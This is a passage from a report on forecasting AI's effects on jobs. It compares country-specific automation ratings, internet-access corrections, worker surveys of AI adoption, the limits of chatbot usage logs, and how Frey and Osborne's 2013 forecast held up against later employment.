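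### Rating the same task separately for each country

Another approach keeps the American task list but rates the tasks separately for each country. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rate 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries, giving 2.33 million ratings. For each rating, the model received a short task title and a country name. It judged whether technology already in ordinary use there could take over a substantial share of the task, reliably and cheaply enough for typical employers to cut the labour they put into it.

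This definition is broader than the exposure scores in earlier sections because it includes robots and conventional software as well as AI. It is also stricter because the technology must be affordable and practical in local workplaces. In the formula, it combines x with some of the conditions that determine adoption.

One example in the paper is buying and selling securities for investment dealers. The model's explanation for Australia was that algorithms have largely replaced manual trading. For Burundi, it was that the country lacks the electronic trading systems that automation would need. By contrast, the explanations for wound care in Greece and Somalia were almost the same: the task needs dexterity and clinical judgement that machines can't supply.

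Garg and colleagues then measured what happens when a forecaster uses the model's American ratings everywhere.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all task-country pairs exposed on the American rating but not on the local one | 43.2% | 6.7% |
| Typical correlation with the American ranking of occupations | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Occupations shared with the American top ten, on average | 4.6 | 7.0 |
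| Share of exposed tasks that conventional rule-based software could take over | Over 50% | About 25% |

The American ratings overstate what employers in poor countries could automate, and they also rank occupations less reliably there. On the paper's scale from 0 to 3, cashiers score 2.12 and interpreters 1.70 in high-income countries, but cashiers score 0.97 and interpreters 1.07 in low-income countries. Heavy-truck drivers also score higher than interpreters in high-income countries, but much lower than interpreters in low-income ones. A likely reason is that automatic checkouts and self-driving vehicles need expensive equipment, while translation needs little more than a phone.

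For a rich country such as Britain, the American ranking of occupations by AI exposure is a reasonable starting point, but a planner should check the occupations at the top. Even with a correlation of 0.95 across several hundred occupations, some can rank very differently, and on average three of the ten most exposed differ from the American list.

### What the held-out tests support

Garg and colleagues tested the country-specific ratings using two sources of data on what firms do. They fitted a model without one country and then checked its predictions for that country.

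The World Bank's Firm Adoption of Technology survey measures how advanced firms' methods are for ordinary functions, from manual processes to specialised digital systems. It has usable data for 12 countries, from Burkina Faso to South Korea. Country-specific ratings predicted the survey results better than a single set of industry scores in 11 of the 12, and reduced the overall prediction error by 12.6%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, records the share of firms that use any AI. Adding the country-specific ratings improved predictions of this share in 19 of 23 countries and cut the typical error from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points.

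These are real gains on data the model had not seen, and few exposure scores have passed such a test. But they came from broad differences between countries. After Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and business function from the World Bank data, the ratings explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. In the European data, the equivalent correlation was -0.30. The tests support adjusting a whole country's score, but they give little support to a claim that a particular task is automatable in Ghana and not in Kenya.

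The World Bank test was also a weak one. The comparison model used the same scores for every country, so it had no information to distinguish South Korea from Burkina Faso. Ratings that reflected only how rich each country is would probably have outperformed it too. The European test was harder because the comparison model included an index of how prepared each country is for AI, and the improvement was smaller.

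Another comparison suggests that the ratings reflect more than income. After removing the effects of income, internet use and region, Garg and colleagues found that countries with higher ratings had a larger share of work-related conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, with correlations of 0.40 across 105 countries and 0.47 across 95. But when they compared the same narrow task across countries, the standardised association between the ratings and Claude use was only 0.02, although it rose to 0.19 for broad categories of work.

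### Why the 7.3% and the 78% do not conflict

In Garg and colleagues' ratings, differences between occupations account for 48.8% of the variance, differences between countries for 43.9%, and differences specific to an occupation in a particular country for only 7.3%. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute 78% of the variance to differences within occupations. These results can both be true, though they seem to conflict, as an invented example shows.

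| Exposure score | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Drivers | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose countries A and B each employ equal numbers of clerks and drivers, and the average score is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Because the occupational mix is the same, the whole gap comes from differences within occupations, and Lewandowski and colleagues' method would attribute 100% of it to them.

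By Garg and colleagues' method, the difference between clerks and drivers accounts for 80% of the variation among the four numbers in the table, and the difference between the countries accounts for the other 20%. The interaction between occupation and country accounts for none, because both occupations score exactly 0.2 lower in B.

The 7.3% therefore measures how far countries depart from a uniform shift up or down across all occupations. The 78% includes the uniform shift, because a lower score for clerks in country B than in country A counts as a difference within an occupation, whether or not drivers score lower too. The decomposition by Garg and colleagues also contains no employment figures, so it cannot show the effect of occupational mix.

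Apart from fixed differences between occupations, about six-sevenths of the variation in the ratings (43.9 of 51.2 points) comes from shifts that affect every occupation in a country equally. Scaling American scores down by a single factor for each country would therefore correct most of the error, except in poor countries, where the ranking of occupations also changes.

The two studies measure different causes, however. Lewandowski and colleagues let tasks differ between countries while holding AI's capabilities fixed, whereas Garg and colleagues let local conditions differ but hold tasks fixed by using one crosswalk for every country. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the American task list limits their results, especially for informal work. No study has yet combined country-specific tasks and conditions on this scale, so each of these two may understate the full difference between countries.

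### An AI model's picture of 124 countries

The largest weakness of the *Global Automation Atlas* is that an AI model produced every rating from its training alone, without being given documents about the country or reports from people who work there. If the model associates poverty with little automation, its ratings will follow income even for tasks where income matters little. Garg and colleagues used the model's explanations to study why automation differs between countries, and those explanations would reflect the same association.

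Garg and colleagues checked the ratings using instructions that named no country, so the checks do not test whether another model's ratings would show the same difference between Australia and Burundi. They measure disagreement about tasks, which is large, as the previous section showed. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated the tasks under the same instructions and agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed in 75.1% of cases and on its exact level in 48.1%. Rewording the instructions changed the first model's answer on exposure for 11 to 16% of a sample of 1,000 tasks.

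In high-income countries, American ratings are overstated relative to local ones for only 6.7% of pairs, while two AI models disagree on a quarter of tasks. For a British forecaster, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice between American and British ratings. In low-income countries the figure is 43.2%, much larger than the disagreement between raters, and workers' survey responses point in the same direction. The direction is well supported, but the precise figure is best treated as one model's estimate.

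Country rankings also depend on how "exposed" is defined. In the Atlas, China has the highest share of exposed tasks, at 61.6%, and South Sudan the lowest, at 3.3%. China may rank above every richer country partly because the Atlas includes exposure to robots. An index limited to language models would be more likely to rank countries with many office workers highest.

### Workers without an internet connection

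Local task lists and local ratings don't show whether a worker can get online. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper for the ILO, corrects for this. It uses the Polish-based scores, which sort exposed occupations into four grades. In grades 1 and 2, AI can do some tasks but people still do many others, so the paper treats AI mainly as a help to the worker. In grades 3 and 4, AI can do most of the tasks, and the risk of replacement is higher.

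Before the correction, about 32% of jobs in high-income countries and 15% in low-income countries are exposed to AI. Most of the gap is in the two higher exposure grades, because rich countries employ more clerks.

Gmyrek and colleagues then used household and skills surveys to find which of these workers have internet access. For 18 countries without such data, they predicted access from each person's age, education, occupation and other characteristics. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only 10% of the people in those jobs have access, so 1.2% of all workers hold exposed jobs and could use the technology. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

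Across the countries studied, 441.8 million jobs are in the grades where AI could help, and 66.9 million of the people in them, or about 15%, are offline. The worldwide number is higher because the sample covers only 43% of global employment and leaves out many of the poorest countries.

Clerks and professionals in the higher grades are much more likely to be online, even in poor countries. Among graduates in low-income countries whose jobs face a high risk of automation, 72% are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that AI may replace office workers in poorer countries before it makes other workers there more productive. No employment data yet supports this forecast about timing. Internet access makes replacement possible, but low wages give employers less reason to pay for it.

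In the formula, the correction only sets a ceiling on a, since someone without a connection cannot use AI for any task. The actual value of a will usually be far below that ceiling. The correction also measures access at home or for personal use, not at work, so a nurse with a smartphone counts as connected even if the hospital's records are on paper. In high-income countries almost everyone is connected, so the correction barely changes a forecast for a British hospital, where other obstacles limit the use of AI.

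Gmyrek and colleagues also looked at tasks in 46 countries. They found that people in developing countries do fewer analytical tasks than people in the same occupations in rich countries. Clerical jobs in developing countries also involve more physical work, such as handling documents. Like Lewandowski and colleagues, they conclude that fixed scores overstate exposure in poorer countries.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the most prominent recent estimates. Its announcement, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), reports that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. Generative AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing ones.

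The announcement presents the similarity of the last two figures as good news for poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues found the same pattern, with a wide gap in automation and a narrow one in assistance, from occupational mix alone, before they considered internet access or differences in tasks. The announcement does not explain how the World Bank made its estimates. If they use fixed scores without correcting for internet access and task differences, 16.2% is closer to an upper limit than to an expected gain. The World Bank says that developing countries must first improve electricity, connections and skills, and adapt AI tools to local languages and institutions. These requirements affect x and a in the formula, but a count of jobs does not include them.

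The totals also depend on definitions. The World Bank's 14.2% is more than twice the 5.5% that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported as highly exposed in high-income countries, though both sources find higher exposure in rich countries than in poor ones.

### Combining the corrections without counting a computer twice

The corrections for local tasks (from surveys), local conditions (from the Atlas) and local access (from the ILO paper) all partly measure whether people work with computers, so multiplying them together would lower the estimate too much.

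Lewandowski and colleagues' scores depend heavily on who uses email. In the Atlas, a country's income and internet use are the strongest predictors of its ratings. Gmyrek and colleagues' access figures come directly from internet use. Their task measures for poorer countries also rely on computer use, because the World Bank survey had many missing answers (38% on average for questions about reading) and they predicted each worker's tasks from the answers to questions about computers. Since both teams' measures depend on the use of digital technology, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

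In a hypothetical country, half the clerks work on paper, so clerks' exposure score is half the American one. Half the clerks also have internet access, and multiplying the score by that share would reduce it to a quarter of the American score. But if the clerks with internet access are the same ones who work on computers, the score should stay at half.

A safer approach is to correct the task data with survey answers and then measure actual use among the same workers, so that the lack of a computer is counted only once. Where no survey exists, the forecaster can apply the one correction that fits the question and give the uncorrected figure as an upper limit. For Mali, the ILO figures give a range from 1.2% of jobs with the correction to 12% without it.

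## How well exposure scores predict actual use of AI

Internet access sets only an upper limit on adoption. To estimate the hours saved, forecasters need the factor a, the share of cases in which workers use AI for a task. Many have no measurement of it and assume that people use AI wherever it can help, or at least that use is highest where exposure is highest. Researchers can now test both assumptions with surveys of workers in the United States and Europe.

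### Asking workers about their ten main tasks

Bick and colleagues used the American survey described earlier to calculate the first AI adoption rates for individual work tasks. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. Each wave of the survey reached about 5,000 adults online, and the four waves together included roughly 14,000 workers. Software matched each respondent's job title to an occupation, and respondents reported doing an average of 4.7 of its ten listed activities.

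By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports, at about 61% each. Almost nobody used it to drive vehicles or collect specimens from patients.

The survey's results are fairly consistent between waves, with adoption rates correlating at 0.73 to 0.76 for the same task and 0.80 to 0.84 for the same occupation. The survey probably undercounts use, because people may not notice AI built into other software, and it misses any task outside an occupation's top ten. But it counts regular users rather than cases, so its rates are probably higher than the share of cases in which people use AI.

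Bick and colleagues then checked how well six exposure scores predict these rates. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption that each score explains, from 0% for a score with no predictive value to 100% for a perfect one.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, α (no credit for added software) | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β (half credit) | 40% | 34% |
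| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ (full credit) | 50% | 44% |
| Felten index | 53% | – |
| Webb's patent score | 23% | – |
| A 2018 score for machine learning | Under 1% | – |

Bick and colleagues give a range of 5 to 53% across occupations, which leaves out the 2018 score. Economists built that score before chatbots existed, so its failure to predict use is weak evidence about newer scores.

The gap between α and ζ matters more, because both come from the same task labels. The α score barely predicts use in 2025 and 2026. The ζ score may do better because developers have since built some of the extra software it assumes, or because it picks out desk jobs in general, as Rai's results would suggest. Either way, the scores aren't interchangeable in forecasts. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, also found large differences in how well exposure measures predict adoption,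 with those based on AI's benchmark results doing better than those based on patents or focused on language models.

Exposure scores can predict which tasks have higher AI use, but they must be fitted to adoption data to predict how high that use is. When Bick and colleagues fitted ζ to their task data, the predicted adoption rate for the highest-scoring tasks was only about 28%. Assuming that everyone uses AI for those tasks would overstate adoption more than threefold.

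### Why clerical workers use AI less than predicted

The largest prediction errors follow a pattern. The table compares the adoption rates ζ predicts for occupations with the rates in the survey.

| Occupation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
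| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Bick and colleagues included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and with 20 people a rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The noisiest estimates also tend to show the biggest gaps, so the figure for construction equipment operators deserves little weight. The clerical result is more reliable because the gaps run in the same direction for several common occupations.

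AI use in health care also falls short of predictions. The score predicts that 28% of people who prepare medical documents use AI for it, but only 15% do. For prescribing treatments, the prediction is 26% and actual use is 5%. Hospital forecasts depend heavily on medical secretaries and medical paperwork, so exposure scores are likely to overstate current use in hospitals by more than in an average workplace.

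Bick and colleagues explain the misses by proposing that a worker uses AI for a task if the gain in productivity outweighs the obstacles to using it. Some obstacles come from the task, such as rules on confidential data, and others from the worker, such as weak computer skills. Exposure scores approximate the gain but leave out the obstacles. Clerical workers may face large obstacles of both kinds, since they often follow standard procedures, handle private records and have little to gain personally from working faster. Jobs where the scores under-predict use tend to give people more freedom over how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not cover most of them.

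### Adding costs and wages to the forecast

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) estimates these costs instead of leaving them out. It starts from comparative advantage, the idea that AI has to do a task more cheaply than a particular worker, not just do it well.

In an invented example, AI halves the time it takes to write a letter, so the task gets the same exposure score everywhere. Using AI costs €6 a letter, including the licence, extra checks and the risk of a mistake. If a clerk earns €30 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write a letter, the letter costs €10 without AI and €11 with it (€5 of time plus €6). If a slower clerk on the same pay takes 40 minutes, the letter costs €20 without AI and €16 with it, so AI is worth using only for the slower clerk. If the slower clerk earned €10 an hour, the letter would cost €6.67 without AI and €9.33 with it, so AI would no longer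 be worth using. Pay and skill can therefore make *a* differ between two countries even when *s*, *x* and *g* are the same.

Lindenlaub and colleagues apply this idea to a representative survey of German employees, in three steps:

1. They estimate how productive workers are at each task relative to their pay.
2. They convert exposure scores into estimates of how productive AI is at the task.
3. They work out what AI must cost to use for each task, given how many people actually use it.

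The resulting index explains almost 60% of the variation in AI use between German occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two approaches give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

The third step makes the comparison uneven, because the model's costs are estimated from data on AI use, while the exposure scores contain no information about use. If few Germans use AI to check documents, the model assigns a high cost to using AI for that task, then predicts low use in jobs that involve a lot of checking. The result is still somewhat informative, because the costs are estimated for each task and can't be adjusted separately for each job. But 60% measures how well the model fits the data used to estimate it. To test how well it forecasts, Lindenlaub and colleagues could estimate the costs from some occupations and predict use in the others, or estimate them in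 Germany and predict use in France.

The 14% is also far below the 40 to 53% that the better scores reach in the American data. The German survey dates from 2024, when fewer people used AI, and the surveys and scores also differ. A score's predictive power in one country and year is therefore a poor guide to its power in another.

### Two workers, one task, different use

A forecast usually gives each task a single value, but people who do the same task differ widely in whether they use AI for it. In about 40% of the tasks in the American survey, between 20% and 50% of workers use AI. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in AI use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%. Accounting for the individual worker raises it to 44%, because some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for none.

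"Who the person is" includes where they work. If a hospital banned chatbots, these data would show only many individuals who don't use AI. The survey can't separate workers' skills and attitudes from their employers' rules, so it can't show how much of the difference a manager could change.

Bick and colleagues tested one explanation, that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others. People who were already using AI six months before the survey used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, but this may only show that enthusiasts start early. So they also calculated how often other people use AI for each worker's other tasks, which does not depend on the worker's own enthusiasm. They estimate that raising a worker's use of AI for other tasks by 10 percentage points raises their use of it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. The estimate is valid only if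 keen users don't end up with more suitable tasks than their colleagues in the same broad group of occupations. Within narrow occupations, people's tasks differ too little for a reliable test.

If the estimate is right, adoption will keep spreading as people gain experience, and a task's adoption rate depends on the job it belongs to. A doctor who uses AI to read research may start to use it for letters too, while a secretary who spends the rest of the day on the phone may not. So an adoption rate for letter writing measured where secretaries write the letters could be wrong for a hospital where doctors write them.

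### What turns exposure into use in 35 European countries

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) covers far more countries, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Overall, 12% said yes, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. These levels are now out of date, but the pattern is still useful.

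Henseke found a strong link between exposure and use. Among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 10.1 percentage point higher rate of use. This difference fell to 6.6 points among people with similar education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 after also accounting for industry, workplace size and type of employment. About half of the raw link therefore reflects the kinds of people and workplaces found in exposed occupations.

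Henseke also compared employees in the same occupation to see which workers are more likely to turn exposure into use. Exposure led to more use among graduates, people whose jobs involve solving problems and making difficult decisions, people with a say in how their organisation is run, and men. In the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI. Workplace size and the freedom to set one's own pace and methods no longer mattered once Henseke considered all these factors together.

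The link between having a say at work and using AI is modest. For employees in occupations one standard deviation more exposed than average, being one standard deviation above average in influence goes with an extra 1.6 points of use. The influence measure covers whether managers consult staff about objectives, involve them in improving work processes and let them apply their own ideas. Employees who get these opportunities may be more likely to try new tools anyway.

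Across countries, the share of workers who use a computer nearly all the time is the best predictor of how strongly exposure translates into use (a correlation of 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, exposure translates into use more strongly where more workers receive training (0.49) and where jobs involve more abstract work (0.41). National income per worker adds almost nothing (0.04). With only 35 countries, these correlations can suggest possible causes but can't establish them.

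Part of the difference between countries may come from the scores. Henseke's index gives an occupation the same score in all 35 countries, so if office workers in one country do more of their work on paper than those in another, they will seem to use AI less than their exposure predicts. The evidence on tasks in the previous section suggests that this happens. It would also help explain why computer use predicts AI use so strongly.

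Henseke also reports that AI use rises more steeply with exposure in countries where more people use AI (a correlation of 0.89), and argues that this is not just arithmetic, because adding the same amount of use to every occupation would not produce it. But a proportional rise would produce it. If use in every occupation is three times as high in country B as in country A, both the average and the gap between high-exposure and low-exposure jobs are also three times as large. The correlation is about what one would expect if countries differed mainly by a single multiplier. In that case, a forecaster could keep the ranking of occupations and scale the level of use for each country, which requires only one good national survey.

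### Why Europe trails the United States

A survey in seven countries shows how large such a multiplier would be and where it might come from. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in January and February 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

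The gap in hours is larger. Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. A forecaster who scaled an American estimate to Britain by the share of users would cut it by about 16%, while scaling by hours would cut it by about half. Hours spent using AI don't count the cases in which workers use it, but they come closer to doing so than a yes-or-no question about use does.

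The prices of the main AI tools are similar in all seven countries, so they can't explain the gap. Bick and colleagues estimated how much of the gap would remain if the European countries had the same mix of workers and firms as the United States. They took the American relationship between AI use and age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size, and applied it to each country's workforce. Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for 6.1 percentage points of the average 10.9-point gap, or about 55%. Two thirds of that comes from occupation, industry and firm size rather than from demographics. Adjusting for these differences removes Sweden's whole gap but widens Britain's, because Britain's mix is already slightly more favourable to AI use than the American one.

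Correcting N would not make an American adoption forecast more accurate for Britain. The best candidate in the survey for why British use is lower is employers' behaviour. Bick and colleagues' calculation accounted for nearly all of the average gap in use between Europe and the United States once it included whether firms encourage staff to use AI. Encouragement and access to tools were both associated with higher use, but AI training was not. This need not contradict Henseke, whose national figure covers workplace training of every kind and may reflect how employers treat staff in general rather than instruction in using chatbots.

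This does not prove that encouragement causes use. Firms may encourage a tool because their staff already like it, and people who use AI may be more likely to remember being encouraged. The same survey links AI use to management practices, such as basing pay and promotion on performance and acting on poor work. A one-standard-deviation increase on an index of these practices is associated with 9.6 points more use. Public employers that pay by grade and length of service would tend to score low on the index, but the association does not show that performance pay would make their staff use AI.

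The gap is also growing. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, use rose by 3.6 points in the United States, but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Any multiplier that estimates European adoption from American adoption should therefore state the date it applies to.

### What chat logs can and cannot measure

Several AI companies have published records of the tasks people use their models for. These logs cover millions of conversations and are up to date, so many researchers use them to measure adoption. The logs often seem to show that exposure scores predict use well, but Bick and colleagues argue that they measure something other than adoption.

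Part of the argument is arithmetic. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

chats about a task ∝ share of all work that the task takes up × adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose scheduling makes up 10% of work and 20% of the people who do it use AI for it, while debugging software makes up 2% of work and 60% use AI for it. If each use takes one chat, scheduling produces more chats (0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, against 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012), although its adoption rate is a third as high. If each use for debugging takes ten chats instead, debugging produces six times as many chats as scheduling. Chat counts alone therefore aren't enough to compare adoption rates. The logs also don't include people who don't use AI, so calculating an adoption rate requires outside data.

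The other problem is sorting the chats into tasks. O\*NET describes many tasks by their purpose, such as preparing a legal document, and the same basic activity can serve many purposes. The program that classifies a chat usually has no information about the user's job, so it tends to pick a task with a general title. In the ChatGPT records, more than 15% of chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations whose O\*NET list includes that task. Lawyers, nurses and managers all edit text, but O\*NET counts it as part of their other tasks. When the program files their chats under editing, their use of AI looks like use by editors.

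A few general tasks make up much of the use in the companies' logs. The ten largest of 332 activities account for 46 to 61% of use in the records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but 22% in the survey. The survey's task shares correlate with the three companies' at only 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10, and the companies' shares correlate with each other at only 0.08 to 0.38.

Those correlations exaggerate the disagreement because a handful of very large tasks drive them. A single activity accounts for between 50% and 64% of the squared difference between the survey and each company's logs. When tasks are compared by rank, the survey's correlations with the logs rise to between 0.35 and 0.57, and the logs correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.69. The logs may be the better source for other questions, such as how much people use AI for editing across all jobs. But a forecast built on O\*NET tasks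 needs adoption rates for those same tasks, and of the two sources, only the survey provides them.

The users in the logs also differ from the workforce in occupation. Yin and Ogut report that people in computing and mathematical occupations hold 3.4% of American jobs but produce 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% on its enterprise version. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produce 0.7% of conversations.

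### Evidence that the predictions were right

The World Bank paper *From predictions to practice*, by Gabriel Demombynes and co-authors, is much more favourable to exposure scores. It compares predicted exposure with a week of Claude conversations from November 2025, matched to occupations through O\*NET. Use was generally high in occupations with high exposure and low in those with low exposure, with very few mismatches. The paper concludes that governments can use the scores to see which workers AI may affect most.

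The main exception was managers, who had high exposure but relatively low use. The World Bank researchers suggest that managers may worry about privacy, lack time to experiment or work in organisations where delegating to AI is not yet normal. But in the American survey, chief executives are among the heaviest users, at 80%. The activity "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures" has the largest share of AI use in the survey (4.1%) and almost none in the logs (0.2% for Claude). The program that sorted the chats probably counted a manager who asked Claude to tidy up a memo as an editor, so the gap between managers' exposure and use may come largely from the sorting.

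The same sorting could also make the scores look more accurate than they are, because both the exposure scores and the chat records depend on the wording of O\*NET tasks. A rater is likely to give a high score to a task description about writing or code, and a program that matches text to tasks is likely to assign chats to it. The scores and the chat records would therefore agree to some extent even if the chats came from people in other jobs. The comparison also works best for easy cases, such as programmers and cleaners.

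The national pattern in the World Bank data is less open to this problem, because identifying a user's country does not require sorting chats into tasks. Claude use per working-age person is about four times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, where computing staff and teachers account for nearly three quarters of use. Murugan and colleagues also find more AI use in countries with higher exposure scores. In Microsoft's data, a score 0.10 higher is associated with 203 more users per 1,000 working-age people. But the share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in the exposure scores, so employment statistics could have given much the same prediction.

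In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) build actual use into their exposure score rather than treating exposure as a prediction of use. Their measure, observed exposure, combines judgments about what language models could do with records of how people use Claude, and gives automated uses more weight. According to Fortune (2026), they found that actual use in most sectors is only a fraction of what the models could do, even in fields such as law and finance, where AI could in theory cover most tasks.

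That finding agrees with the surveys, but the size of the fraction is specific to Claude, because the records leave out people who use only ChatGPT or Copilot. The measure also reflects the make-up of Claude's users. When Yin and Ogut reweighted it to match the American workforce, its association with official projections of job growth shrank by 45%. Observed exposure is better evidence about what Claude's users do than about how many workers in an occupation use AI.

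### When both sides can be right

The favourable and unfavourable results mostly concern different questions. Henseke's figures support both: the most exposed workers were about 16 times as likely to use AI as the least exposed, but three quarters of the most exposed did not use it. When the World Bank researchers say that exposure indices work, they mean that more exposed workers are more likely to use AI. The share of exposed workers who actually use it matters to anyone who needs a value for *a*.

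How well a score seems to predict AI use also depends on the level at which researchers check it. The table shows the largest share of variation that any score explains at each level in the American survey.

| What the score has to predict | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Average use in an occupation | 53% |
| Average use for a task | 44% |
| Whether a particular worker uses AI at work | 9% |
| Whether a particular worker uses AI for a particular task | 3% |

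The same score looks strong in the first row and weak in the third because averaging over an occupation removes the differences between its workers. A worker's exact occupation explains only 18% of the differences in AI use between individuals, so an occupational score that explains 9% captures about half of what any such score could. That may be enough for a national forecast. The score is a weaker guide for a single hospital, because the hospital's own rules and tools affect all its staff at once and their effects do not average out.

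A score can also explain much of the variation in use and still give the wrong total. If use halved in every occupation and task, the first two percentages in the table would not change. In the seven-country survey, Bick and colleagues asked AI users how much time it had saved them in the past week. With non-users counted as zero, the savings came to 2.3% of all working time in the United States and 1.0 to 1.8% in the European countries. A forecaster who took the average β score of 0.30 from 2023, and assumed that everyone uses AI for all exposed tasks and that it halves the time they take, would expect savings of 15%. The American figure is less than a sixth of that. The reported savings are workers' own estimates, but the 15% was far too high for early 2026. It may prove right for a later year, because savings will grow as more people use AI.

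Exposure scores can also get the ranking wrong for jobs that matter to a public employer. The ζ score predicts higher AI use among medical secretaries (61%) than among chief executives (52%), but in the survey, 17% of medical secretaries and 80% of chief executives use it. A hospital that used the score to find where AI was already saving time would look first at its secretaries and probably find little time saved.

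## What happened to jobs that were forecast to be automated

People often use exposure scores to predict how many jobs will disappear, which takes more assumptions than predicting who will use AI. The formula gives hours saved and output gained, so to turn saved hours into lost jobs, a forecaster must also assume that demand stays the same. Suppose AI cuts the hours an insurer needs for each claim by 20%. If the number of claims doesn't change, the insurer needs 20% fewer staff. If claims grow by 25%, it needs as many staff as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). When a forecast doesn't match later employment, the error could therefore be in any factor in the formula or in the assumption about demand.

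### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known forecast of this kind is now old enough to check. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated which American jobs computers and robots could take over. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O\*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations whose labels they felt surest about.
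2. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent three barriers to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine ratings. They then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
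4. They counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

The method treats an occupation as a single task that machines can do either completely or not at all, and it leaves out adoption.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, so if they mislabelled accountants, a classifier with a perfect score would make the same mistake.

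The group that labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable may well have been wrong. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that O\*NET's list of tasks for these jobs includes interviewing workers and recommending financial controls. The group also had to assume that the necessary data already existed, so it did not consider the work of collecting them. Of the 13 non-routine professional and technical occupations that the group labelled automatable, 12 score average or above for gathering information.

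Frey and Osborne's results also contradict their theory that dexterity is a barrier to automation. Their high-risk occupations need more manual dexterity on average (36 on their scale) than their low-risk ones (22). The share of workers counted as high-risk also depends on the cut-off. Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, Coelli and Borland put it at 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

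Researchers and consultants nevertheless applied the American probabilities to Britain, Germany, Japan, Australia, South Africa and other countries, and a 2016 World Bank report applied them to 40 developing countries. Any errors in the labels also affect those estimates.

### Checks against employment from 2008 to 2024

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in employment in 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The link was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the cut-off. Employment grew 6.6 percentage points less in an occupation with a probability of 1 than in one with a probability of 0. But the probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation in growth.

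Even that small link mostly disappeared, and was no longer reliable, when Coelli and Borland sorted jobs by whether they were routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, a classification economists had used since 2003. Employment in routine cognitive jobs, mainly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three types grew by 11 to 12%. One of the largest misses was personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne rated as high risk but whose number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years.

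A 2022 review by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracked employment from 1999 in 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. Between 2008 and 2018, employment in these occupations grew by 7.5%, compared with 6.6% for all occupations and the 7.8% that BLS had projected a decade earlier. It grew by 13.9% in the ten occupations that earlier computers had barely affected, such as truck driving and cleaning, and by 2.7% in the other 17, such as telemarketing and programming.

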